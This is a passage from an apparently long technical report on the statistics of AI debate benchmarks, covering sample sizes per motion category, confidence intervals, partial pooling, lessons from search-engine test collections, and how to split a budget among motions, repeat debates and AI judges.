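The gain on technologies is more than twice the gain on COVID-19, but people corrected a larger share of their errors in the debates about COVID-19. If they had started at 41.3% on COVID-19 and still corrected that share, they would have gained about 20 points. Technologies appears to be the better topic because people knew so little about it at the start.

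Claude Sonnet 4 changed the same share of right answers to wrong ones as the people did. If it had started at 41.3% accuracy and kept its own rates of changing answers in each direction, it would have gained 6 percentage points instead of losing 6. By this calculation, debate improves its accuracy on any set of questions where it starts below about 63%.

These rates are rough. Sonnet's correction rate is based on only 28 errors, five of which were corrected, and it might be lower on harder questions. People who guess twice will also sometimes switch to the right answer without learning anything. Neither study had a group that answered twice without reading any arguments, so these switches can't be subtracted. Still, studies that compare topics should report both rates as well as the net gain.

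### Which comparisons isolate topic

The effect of hidden information is easy to mistake for an effect of topic, because whether information is hidden depends on the judge as well as the question. A story that judges aren't allowed to read is hidden from all of them. But the facts about fusion reactors were new to many of Carro and colleagues' human judges and were probably in the models' training data. The same topic can therefore resemble a hidden-text task for people but not for models.

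Findings also depend on whether the judge can check an argument. In all these studies the researcher can check the answers, but the judge often can't. A judge can trace a program by hand or test a rule against a puzzle's examples, but a person judging a claim about vaccines has to decide which cited source to trust, unless the experiment verifies quotations as Khan and colleagues did.

The available comparisons separate these influences to different degrees:

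| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in one study, COVID-19 or technologies in another | Almost nothing | Topic, models, judges, hidden information |
| Graduate science questions with and without an expert explanation for the debaters (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | Questions, models | Hidden information |
| Eight model judges on ten technologies (Carro and colleagues) | Topics, debaters | Judge |
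| Code and logic in February 2026 (Elasky and Nakasako) | Models, formats | Subject, difficulty, how a judge can check an answer |
| Code and logic in May 2026 (Elasky and colleagues) | Format | Subject, models, difficulty |
| Ten technologies with one another (Carro and colleagues) | Models, format, type of statement | Topic, starting knowledge |

The February experiment gives the best evidence that the kind of problem matters when the models stay the same. Elasky and Nakasako let debaters and advisers write four versions of each speech and submit the best one. With a single proposed solution, this improved debate relative to consultancy on logic puzzles by 10.5 points for one pair of models and 8.8 for the other. On code, it favoured consultancy by about 2 points for both pairs. But this difference may come from difficulty rather than anything particular to code or logic, because the puzzles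 were much harder. Both GPT-5 proposers were right in 82% of rounds on code and 44% on puzzles.

The last row of the table comes closest to isolating the effect of topic, but it has too few people per topic to show a difference. A better experiment would use the same debaters and judges throughout, write claims of the same form on several topics, and match the topics on how often judges are right before the debate. It would also give the debaters a hidden source in half the debates on each topic. Researchers could then see whether results still differ by topic when judges' starting knowledge and access to sources are the same.

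Even that experiment would cover only subjects with known correct answers. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper lists open-ended research and value judgments among the tasks that would most need debate, because nobody can mark the answers. Success on stories, puzzles and mathematics is evidence about open-ended research and value judgments only if debate works similarly when the judge has no answer to find.

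## How many motions each category needs

Nine people per topic were too few to show which of Carro and colleagues' ten technologies suited debate. A motion suite can fail in the same way if its categories are too small, but the author can work out in advance how large they have to be. The answer depends on the aim:

- Estimating a win rate means saying how often a model wins debates about health, give or take so many points.
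- Detecting a gap means showing that model A is better than model B at debating health.
- A stable ranking puts all the models in an order that a new suite of the same size would largely reproduce.

An overall ranking uses motions from every category, so it can be reliable even when no single category has enough motions to support a claim about that category. The numbers below are for independent motions. A suite with near-duplicates needs more motions, in proportion to its design effect.

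### From a margin of error to a detectable gap

In a nearly even contest, a win rate estimated from $n$ motions has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. A margin of 20 percentage points therefore requires 24 motions, 10 points requires 96, and 5 points requires 384.

Detecting a ten-point gap takes about twice as many motions as estimating a win rate to within ten points. Suppose A's true win rate against B is 60%, and they debate once on each of 96 motions. The result differs significantly from 50% only if A wins about 60% or more of the debates. A will fall short of that about half the time, so about half of such experiments would miss the gap. The chance of detecting a real gap is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

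To reach 80%, the author has to put the threshold for significance lower down in the range of results that A is likely to get. If the models were equal, a significant result at the 5% level would have to exceed 50% by $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. If A's true win rate is $p$, about 80% of experiments will give a result above $p - 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Setting the two points equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

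For a true win rate of 60%, the numerator is about 1.39 and the denominator 0.1, so $n$ is 13.9 squared, or 194.

| A's true win rate against B | Lead in rating points | Motions, one debate each | Motions, corrected for ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 29 | 50 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 80 |
| 65% | 108 | 85 | 145 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | 330 |
| 55% | 35 | 783 | 1,328 |

Halving the rating gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of motions needed. A suite with 50 motions per category can identify a model that dominates a subject, but it will usually miss a lead of 35 or even 70 rating points.

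The table applies only when A and B debate each other. Suppose instead that each debates a third model, Z, and that A's true win rate is 60% and B's is 50%. Both measured rates contain error, so the comparison takes about 387 debates per model, or 775 in all, four times as many as direct debates require. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. This helps if A and B tend to do well against Z on the same motions. A correlation of 0.3 between their scores would reduce the number to about 271 debates per model.

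Software for ordinary benchmarks may assume this indirect design. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a program that calculates sample sizes with the formula for two separate success rates. Anyone who used that program to plan direct debates would run about twice as many as necessary.

### What swapping sides saves

A side-swapped matchup gives two debates per motion. If the motions are balanced and the two results are independent, 97 motions are enough for the 194 debates in the table.

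On unbalanced motions, swapping sides also reduces the number of debates needed. The next table uses the model of skill and motion effects from the section on difficulty, with A ahead by 0.4 in log-odds, and assumes random side assignment in single debates. Its figures are about twice the 47 and 115 motions given in that section, because those numbers only put A's lead at 1.96 standard errors, which gives a power of about 50%.

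| Motion effect | Motions, one debate each | Motions, sides swapped | Debates, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 318 | 125 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,089 | 231 | 462 |

Single debates need more motions because much of the result depends on which model happened to get the easier side.

The second debate on a motion is less useful when its result tends to match the first. For example, if A knows more than B about tariffs, it may win on both sides of a tariff motion. When the two results have a correlation of $r$, the number of motions needed is $(1+r)/2$ times the number for single debates. With $r$ at 0.3, swapping sides reduces the motions needed to detect a 60% win rate from 194 to about 126, but increases the debates from 194 to about 252.

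### Testing ten categories at once

An author who compares two equally good models in ten categories, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A gap in any category must then be significant at the 0.5% level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81. This requires about 70% more motions per category, as the last column of the first table shows.

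Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real gaps. It sorts the categories by p-value and tests the smallest at 5% divided by ten, the next at 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. The Bonferroni figures are therefore slightly cautious for planning.

Chandrahas shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter even on a very large test, using a published table of nine language models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Nine models form 36 pairs, and after Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Without the correction, all three would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Comparing the models question by question would probably have made some of the gaps significant, but Chandrahas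 had only the overall scores.

The correction has to count every comparison the author might have reported. The LLM Debate Benchmark's June 2026 snapshot has 35 models, which form 595 pairs, and ten themes, so there are 5,950 possible comparisons. Correcting for all of them would raise the number of motions needed for a 60% win rate from 194 to about 700 for each pair in each theme. Naming a few comparisons before the debates begin requires far fewer motions.

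A claim that A is better at health than at trade needs a separate test of whether its win rates in the two categories differ. Suppose A beats B in 70% of health debates and 50% of trade debates. Showing that A leads on health takes 47 health motions, but showing that the two win rates differ takes about 93 motions in each category. Authors often skip this test and instead point out that a lead is significant in one category but not in the other. That pattern proves little, because it would also appear if A won 62% of debates in one category and 58% in the other and the significance threshold fell between them.

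### What existing categories can show

Themes in the LLM Debate Benchmark range from 7 to 135 topics. The next table shows what we could learn about two models from one debate on each motion in a category of 7, 24 or 135 motions. It uses an exact test at the 5% level, with no correction for testing several categories.

| Motions | 95% margin, simple formula | Chance of detecting a true 60% | Chance of detecting a true 70% |
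|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37 points | 3% | 8% |
| 24 | 20 points | 10% | 39% |
| 135 | 8 points | 60% | Over 99% |

With seven motions, A's lead is significant only if A wins every debate. If A's true win rate is 70%, this happens 8% of the time, and the reported win rate of 100% is then 30 points too high. Comparisons within small categories therefore miss most real gaps and overstate the ones they detect.

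These figures are also optimistic for the benchmark itself, because most pairs of models debate very few of its topics. The snapshot has 1,569 side-swapped matchups, an average of about 2.6 per pair of models and 90 per model. If the matchups are spread evenly over the topics, a model has about 18 in the largest theme and one in the smallest. About 90 matchups are enough for a rough overall rating of a model, but ratings by theme would be mostly noise.

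Giving every model 25 matchups in every theme would take 4,375 matchups, or 2.8 times as many as in the snapshot. This would help less in the smallest theme, where each model would have to debate each of the seven topics three or four times.

Experiments with human debaters are usually smaller still, because experts' time is expensive. Belluzzo and colleagues ran 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and experienced human debaters, and the model had a win rate of 51.2%. Counting each debate once gives a margin of error of at most 9.8 points, so the true rate could be from about 41% to 61%. An experiment this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one side truly wins about 64% of debates.

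A win rate of 51.2% is exactly 256 of the 500 verdicts that five raters per debate would have given across 100 debates. It is impossible if each debate counts once, as a win, a tie or a loss. Treating the 500 verdicts as independent would wrongly shrink the margin of error to 4.4 points. The 20 human debaters are another source of dependence, because each took part in five debates on average and a strong debater will tend to do well in all of them. If the results of one person's debates have a correlation of 0.2, the margin could be as wide as 13 points.

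The data are therefore consistent with Llama being competitive with these debaters, but they don't show that it was equally good. Showing that a model's true win rate lies between 45% and 55% would take about 860 independent debates, even if the rate were exactly 50%. Results by domain would be far less certain. If the 100 debates were divided equally among ten domains, each domain's win rate would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

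Belluzzo and colleagues also rank Llama sixth of 21 debaters by average quality score. Llama's average comes from 100 debates, while each person's comes from about five, so some people probably placed above or below Llama by luck. Repeating the debates could move Llama several places, even with the same model.

### Intervals for small categories

The simple formula gives a margin of 37 points for seven motions, but this figure is unreliable. The formula treats the possible results as a smooth bell curve around the true win rate, but seven debates without ties have only eight possible results. The usual version also calculates the standard error from the measured win rate, so a model that wins all seven debates gets a standard error of zero, as if its true win rate were known to be 100%.

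*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tests the alternatives on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed results, was also unreliable. If a model won all seven debates, every sample contains only wins, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Two other methods produced intervals that contained the true score close to 95% of the time, even for small sets.

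One of them is the Wilson interval. It contains every true win rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it works out the standard error separately for each of those rates. For a measured win rate $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The other is a Bayesian interval, which treats all true win rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any results are counted. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the true win rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $w+1$ and $l+1$, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

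| Result of seven debates | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wins | 20% to 94% | 25% to 84% | 24% to 84% |
| 6 wins | 60% to 112% | 49% to 97% | 47% to 97% |
| 7 wins | 100% to 100% | 65% to 100% | 63% to 100% |

After six wins in seven debates, the usual interval lies entirely above 50% and extends to an impossible 112%. The other two include 50%, so they don't establish that the model is better than its opponent. If a model's true win rate is 80%, the usual interval for seven debates contains it only 76% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 97% of the time.

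Side-swapped matchups can end in ties, which neither method was designed for. An author can still use the Wilson formula by counting each tie as half a win. The interval will then be somewhat too wide, because ties reduce the spread of the scores, but this is safer than an interval that is too narrow.

### Borrowing strength from other categories

A better interval adds no information to a small category, but results from the other categories can. Partial pooling estimates each category's win rate as a compromise between the category's own results and the model's overall rate. The author needs some assumption about how much categories vary, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* contains a suitable model for questions that come in groups. Each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate $\theta$, and a number $d$ sets how closely the groups' rates cluster. If $\theta$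 and $d$ are known, the best estimate for a category with $w$ wins in $n$ debates is

$$\frac{w + d\theta}{n + d},$$

as if the author had added $d$ imaginary debates at the overall rate.

Suppose a model's overall rate is 55% and $d$ is 20, so its true rates in different categories have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Six wins in seven debates then give an estimate of 63%, with an interval of about 44% to 80%, instead of the raw rate of 86%. For a category with 95 wins in 135 debates, the estimate only drops from 70% to 68%.

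Under these assumptions, partial pooling reduces the typical error for a seven-motion category from about 18 points to 9. Ignoring the seven debates and reporting 55% would give a typical error of 11 points, so most of the improvement comes from the other categories rather than the seven debates.

The choice of $d$ matters a lot. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses the model mainly to estimate an overall score, and its starting assumption for $d$ has an average of 1. A $d$ of 1 means a standard deviation of about 35 points between groups, which might suit reading passages of very different difficulty but seems far too much for debate domains. It would still give an estimate of 82% for the category with six wins in seven. A debate author could estimate $d$ from the larger categories or from older models' results, though ten categories give only a rough idea of how much categories vary.

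Partial pooling also assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that the author has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect any particular category to differ from the rest. That assumption would fail if, for example, a developer had trained a model to be cautious about religion. Pooling would then move the model's poor results on religion towards its average and hide the weakness that readers most need to know about. An author who suspects such a difference should leave that category out of the pooling. The published table should include the raw wins and losses in any case, because pooled rates look alike partly because of the pooling itself.

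### What search-engine tests show about stable rankings

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have argued for half a century about how many test items they need to rank search systems reliably. They test every system on the same list of topics, each describing what a user wants to find, and average each system's scores. Their recommendations range from 25 to 1,000 topics, mainly because they used different criteria.

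*A few good topics* traces the debate back to 1976, when Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen held that fewer than 75 topics were of little use, 250 were usually acceptable and 1,000 were sometimes necessary. Later researchers accepted far fewer. *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (Rahman, Kutlu and Lease, 2020) reports that Voorhees found rankings based on five or ten topics relatively unstable, while 25 or more gave a stable order. This finding applies to the ranking as a whole, which can be stable even if many neighbours in it are impossible to tell apart.

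Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, measured how often comparisons between search systems went wrong and supported the rule that a good experiment needs at least 25 topics and preferably 50. They added that the number depends on the scoring method. Counting the relevant documents among the first 30 results produced about twice as many errors as average precision, which accounts for where all the relevant documents appear in the list. For scores based on the first ten results, they recommended many more than 50 topics or a very large gap between systems.

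A stricter criterion is whether another set of topics of the same size would reverse the conclusion. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, calculated how often this happens for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger sets. With 50 topics, two retrieval systems' scores had to differ by 0.05 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 95% confidence that another set would rank them in the same order.

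The same criterion can be applied to debates. If model A's true win rate against model B is 55%, two separate suites of 25 motions each, with one debate per motion, will rank the models in opposite orders 43% of the time. This falls to 27% with 100 motions per suite and about 4% with 400.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Statistical Power in Retrieval Experimentation*, used power as the criterion, as in the formula for debates above, and recommended about 150 topics. Sakai later used power analysis to argue for potentially hundreds, because tests with the usual number of topics could miss many real differences. Roitero (2020), in *Cheap IR Evaluation*, reviews these results and finds that they conflict less than they seem, because the number of topics needed depends on how similar the systems are, and the earlier studies compared less similar systems.

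The number of topics needed can vary widely within one field. In Dinçer's *Design of information retrieval experiments* (2013), 50 topics were enough on average to make an observed difference of 0.035 significant, but individual pairs of systems needed from 10 to 722. Dinçer's formula also omits the term for power, so an experiment planned with it would detect a true difference of 0.035 only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly twice as many topics, which is the same difference as between the 96 and 194 motions in the debate example.

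Webber and colleagues also examined adding topics until the test reaches the desired power. This is more efficient than fixing the number from earlier data or a trial, but it biases the experiment towards finding both power and significance. Adding motions until a result becomes significant also causes false alarms. With two equally good models, checking for significance at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Fixing the number of motions in advance, or using a test designed for repeated checks, avoids this problem. Webber and colleagues also found that earlier data and small trials gave poor estimates of how much scores vary between topics. This is less of a problem for debates, because the spread of wins and losses depends only on the win rate, but estimating the correlation between related motions poses the same difficulty.

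For a ranking of many models, agreement between whole rankings is a more useful criterion than the gap between any two models. Kendall's tau measures this agreement, and a value of 0.8 means that two rankings order 90% of pairs the same way. Roitero describes an experiment in which random sets of 22 topics produced rankings with an average tau of 0.8 against the ranking from the full test. This overstates the reliability of 22 topics, because the full test included those topics, and two separate sets of 22 would have agreed less.

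Debates need larger numbers because a debater gets only a win, a tie or a loss, while a search system gets a graded score on each topic. Suppose the models' true ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, and each model has independent debates against opponents of about its own strength. Two separate runs would order 90% of pairs the same way with about 235 debates per model, and 95% with about 970. The LLM Debate Benchmark's snapshot has about 180 debates per model, so two runs of that size would agree on just under 90% of pairs. If the ratings were closer together, it would take more debates to reach the same agreement.

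Dividing 235 debates equally among ten categories leaves about 24 per category, or 12 side-swapped matchups. All 235 debates together can support a reasonable overall ranking, but a win rate from 12 matchups has a margin of error of about 20 points even under favourable assumptions.

### Recommended minimums

The table below rounds the earlier results and assumes independent, balanced motions. The rows on gaps apply to two models that debate each other directly, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. A category needs more motions if the motions are related. It also needs more if judges often disagree, because random verdicts pull win rates towards 50%.

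The table sets a minimum of 25 motions for any category with its own published win rate, even where swapping sides would allow fewer. This minimum is a judgment rather than a calculated value. A dozen motions may give a tolerable margin of error, but they can hardly represent all the disputes in a domain such as health. For categories with fewer than 25 motions, it is better to report the wins, ties and losses with a Wilson interval and not to rank the models.

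| Aim | Motions per category, one debate each | Motions per category, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a win rate to within 20 points | 25 | 25 |
| Estimate a win rate to within 10 points | 100 | 50 |
| Detect a 70% win rate in one category named in advance | 50 | 25 |
| Detect a 60% win rate in one category named in advance | 200 | 100 |
| Detect a 60% win rate in any of ten categories | 330 | 165 |
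| Show that a model wins 70% in one category and 50% in another | 95 in each | 50 in each |
| Rank all models overall, with ten equal categories and no results by category | 24 per model | 12 per model |

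## Dividing a fixed budget among motions, repeat debates and judges

Few authors can afford the recommended number of motions in every category. They can spend what they have on more motions, repeat matchups on existing motions, or more judges. Which helps most depends on where the error in the measured gap between two models comes from.

### Splitting the error into parts

Suppose models A and B have $m$ side-swapped matchups on each of $n$ motions, and the same $k$ judges read every debate. A's measured lead can differ from its true lead for four reasons:

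- Motions: A is further ahead on some motions than on others, so its lead depends on which ones the suite contains.
- Judges: some judges consistently prefer A's style, and others prefer B's.
- Reruns: the models write different speeches each time they debate a motion, and the winner may change.
- Leftover disagreement: judges differ over individual debates without any consistent pattern.

If these sources are independent, the variance of the measured lead (the square of its standard error) is

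$$\frac{V_{\text{motion}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{rerun}}}{nm} + \frac{V_{\text{left}}}{nmk}.$$

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula for tests in which language models grade answers. Each part of the formula shrinks only when a quantity in its denominator increases.

| Purchase | Motions | Judges | Reruns | Leftover disagreement |
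|---|---|---|---|---|
| New motions | Shrinks | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Repeat matchups | No change | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| More judges | No change | Shrinks | No change | Shrinks |

Published estimates of these variances come from tests other than debate, and the largest source of variance differs from test to test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, which has an answer key and no judge. On a safety test with three AI judges, differences between the judges accounted for 44%, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%.

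### If new motions cost nothing

An author with a large pool of filtered and labelled motions pays nothing extra to use another one. The budget then limits only the total number of matchups, $N = nm$. With the judges held fixed, the part of the variance that the author can still influence is

$$\frac{V_{\text{motion}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{rerun}}}{N}.$$

The budget fixes the second term, so the best plan is to make $n$ as large as possible, with one matchup on each of $N$ motions.

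For example, suppose A's expected score against B varies between motions with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and results on the same motion vary around its expected score with a standard deviation of about 33 points. The variance between reruns is then about four times the variance between motions. A hundred matchups give a standard error of 3.7 points on 100 motions, 5.0 points on 20 motions with five matchups each, and 6.2 points on ten motions with ten each. New motions reduce the error more than reruns do, even though most of the noise comes from reruns, because a matchup on a new motion helps average out both kinds of noise.

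In Messing's test on MMLU, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used new questions first and varied the prompt's wording only when the questions ran out. A debate author who has used every motion in the pool should likewise spend the rest of the budget on repeats or judges.

Calculating a standard error doesn't require repeat debates, because the spread of scores across motions already includes the chance variation in each matchup. Some repetition can still be best when the aim isn't a simple average. For example, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives that an intermediate number of items is best for a measure in which part of the noise is squared.

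### If motions are expensive

A new motion can cost much more than a matchup if people have to write it, label it twice, check it for near-duplicates and test its side balance. Let $c_{\text{motion}}$ be the cost of a motion and $c_{\text{matchup}}$ the cost of a matchup. A budget $C$ pays for $C/(c_{\text{motion}} + m\,c_{\text{matchup}})$ motions, which makes the variance

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(V_{\text{motion}} + \frac{V_{\text{rerun}}}{m}\right)\left(c_{\text{motion}} + m\,c_{\text{matchup}}\right).$$

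Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $m$. One grows with every repeat and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of matchups per motion is therefore

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{motion}}}{c_{\text{matchup}}} \times \frac{V_{\text{rerun}}}{V_{\text{motion}}}}.$$

If a motion costs five times as much as a matchup and the rerun variance is four times the between-motion variance, $m$ is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The next table shows what a budget worth 900 matchups buys in this case.

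| Matchups per motion | Motions | Total matchups | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 90 | 450 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 36 | 720 | 3.0 points |

Four and five repeats per motion are equally good, and the error changes little for numbers close to these. Using three raises the error by only about 2% and leaves room for 112 motions, so an author who also cares about coverage should choose slightly fewer repeats than the formula gives.

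The cost ratio is usually lower for a benchmark than for a single comparison, because many pairs of models share each motion. If ten models form 45 pairs and every pair debates every motion, each pair's share of a motion's cost falls from the cost of five matchups to a ninth of the cost of one. The formula then gives $\sqrt{4/9}$, or 0.67, which is below the minimum of one, so repeats are not worthwhile. Repeats mainly suit small experiments with carefully prepared motions.

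The variance ratio has to come from a trial, such as one that runs the same matchup twice on each of 30 motions. Half the average squared difference between a motion's two results estimates the rerun variance. Subtracting half the rerun variance from the variance of the motions' average scores gives the between-motion variance. The reruns have to use newly generated responses. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a service between the researcher and the models had returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the rerun noise look like zero.

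Zhu and colleagues' figures suggest that strong models vary little between attempts. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' answers, the estimated variance between repeated answers was zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results probably vary much more when a debate is repeated, because a small change in one speech can reverse a close verdict.

### Many topics or many judgments

Researchers who test search engines on a fixed budget face a similar choice between having many documents judged for a few topics and having a few documents judged for many topics. Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease (2017), in *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation*, report that earlier studies fairly consistently favoured many topics with few judgments each. In one of those studies, however, 250 topics with 20 judgments each were as reliable as 600 topics with ten, and took 1,000 fewer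 judgments in total.

The earlier studies assumed that researchers pick topics at random. Kutlu and colleagues trained software on older tests to choose topics that would reproduce the full ranking of search systems. When the software chose the topics, using fewer topics with more judgments each often gave a better ranking for the same money, although more topics were still better in almost every case when the choice was random.

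The time needed to develop a topic also mattered. It was about two minutes in one project and four hours at NIST, the American standards institute that runs many of these tests. In a simulation with 40 hours of assessors' time and about ten minutes per topic, 50 chosen topics gave a rank correlation of 0.888 with the full ranking, compared with 0.868 for all 149. Hurried topics may also lead to inconsistent judgments. When Kutlu and colleagues built that assumption into their simulations, it was often better to use the budget for clearer topics than for more judgments.

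Finally, assessors work faster on a familiar topic. Their median time per document was 15 seconds when they judged eight documents per topic and nine seconds when they judged 128. People who judge debates would probably speed up too, but they would bring opinions from the first debate on location data to the second. That would make their verdicts less independent, which could cancel the benefit of working faster. AI judges that start afresh with each debate don't get faster with familiarity, but they don't carry over opinions either.

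### What one judge can't measure

Adding motions can't correct for a judge who consistently favours one model's style. Anand measured how large this bias is with about 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers. In the main design, nine AI judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts). The systems answered prompts from MT-Bench, two other public tests (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard), and a set that Anand had screened for how well it separated systems.

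Anand's measure of reliability is the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from real differences between the systems, with 0.8 as the conventional target. If $V_{\text{system}}$ is the variance of those real differences and $V_{\text{lean}}$ is the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems, the reliability of a single judge approaches

$$\frac{V_{\text{system}}}{V_{\text{system}} + V_{\text{lean}}}$$

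as the number of items grows. It can never go higher, because $V_{\text{lean}}$ shrinks only with more judges.

This ceiling depends on which judges the researcher includes. Three of Anand's nine judges were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge served through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the more realistic panel. The table also shows how many judges are needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

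| Items | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the four ceilings reach 0.8 with the six current judges, but none does with all nine. The existence of a ceiling follows from the formula, but its height depends on the panel, and Anand's six judges came from only two companies. The height also depends on the judges' instructions. On the same MT-Bench prompts, using the test's own scoring instructions, with a wider scale and some reference answers, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to three. Improving a debate judge's instructions might therefore cost less than adding more judges.

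### Why pairwise verdicts help

Debate judges pick a winner instead of awarding points, which removes most of this problem. In a smaller experiment, Anand compared each of 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts. Four judges chose the better answer in each pair and saw the pair in both orders. For the 11 systems with complete results, the variance from judges' leanings was 0.0011, compared with 0.0801 from real differences between systems. The ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000.

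Anand's explanation is that "which is better?" is a much clearer question than "what score does this deserve?" A judge who awards points needs a standard for what earns a 3 or a 4, and judges can apply different standards to different styles. Messing's results from Arena votes are consistent with this. Averaging over three judges and five wordings of the prompt improved agreement with human voters by 5.5 percentage points when the judges scored answers, but by only 1.3 when they compared pairs.

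One judge may not be enough to separate two close rivals, even when the ceiling is high. Anand's systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini and won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, so the differences between them were large. Putting the variance of 0.0011 into Anand's formula for the smallest detectable difference gives about 9.2 percentage points with one judge and unlimited items, and 6.5 points with two judges. For 805 items, Anand reports 9.8 and 7.1 points. If debates behave similarly, an author with several hundred motions would gain more from a second judge than from any number of further motions.

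These figures are uncertain because they rest on four judges and a single baseline opponent. A judge's leanings could also be stronger in a debate than in a choice between two chatbot answers, because it weighs long arguments on a subject where it may already favor one side.

Pairwise judging adds a bias from the order in which judges see the systems. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when judges saw it first than when they saw it second. An experiment that always showed one system first would overstate its win rate by about 4.3 points, half the difference, compared with a balanced one. The advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so a single correction wouldn't work for every result. Debate experiments also need to balance the order, but the 8.6-point figure doesn't apply to them, since Carro and colleagues'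 AI debates favoured the second speaker, who can answer what the first has said.

### Which judges to buy

Asking the same judge to read a debate again is rarely a good use of the budget. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), generating new answers changed the scores more than having the same three judges regrade the old ones. A judge can also repeat the same bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on pairs of answers. The share of verdicts for the answer in one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for the least biased judge and 19.2 for the most biased. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were off by more than ten points although their verdicts hardly changed between runs.

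Several judges can take turns grading without using more calls than one judge would. Zhu and colleagues compared ways to spend five judge calls per question on MT-Bench, using the average of a five-judge panel as the standard. A single judge ranked a different model first than the panel did in 51% of repeated samples. This fell to 27% when all five judges graded one answer, and to 20% when the judges rotated over five different answers. With ten times the budget, a single judge still chose a different leader about half the time. Rotation did so in 0.2% of samples, though it can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

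If judges rotate, the same judge should read both debates of a matchup, because two judges who favour different sides would add noise. The order of motions should also be random within each domain. Otherwise one judge might read all the health debates, and its preferences would look like the models' strengths on health. If reading a debate costs far less than generating one, it may be better for the whole panel to read every debate.

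Anand calculated how best to divide a fixed number of judge calls when judges score answers. On MT-Bench, the best division was 30 items and four judges for 120 calls, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080 calls. At every budget, it was best to run each judge on each item only once. Debates probably need fewer judges than this, since pairwise verdicts need fewer judges than scores do and the calculation ignores the cost of producing what the judges read.

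Judge calls can be spread unevenly. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more calls to items with more variable scores, to minimise the largest error on any single item. That suits an author who wants to publish a verdict on every motion, but not one who only needs the average. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) also accounts for differences in judges' price and variance. A judge with low variance can still be biased, so an author who chose judges this way could end up relying on one like Qwen 3 8B.

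### Screening motions for separation

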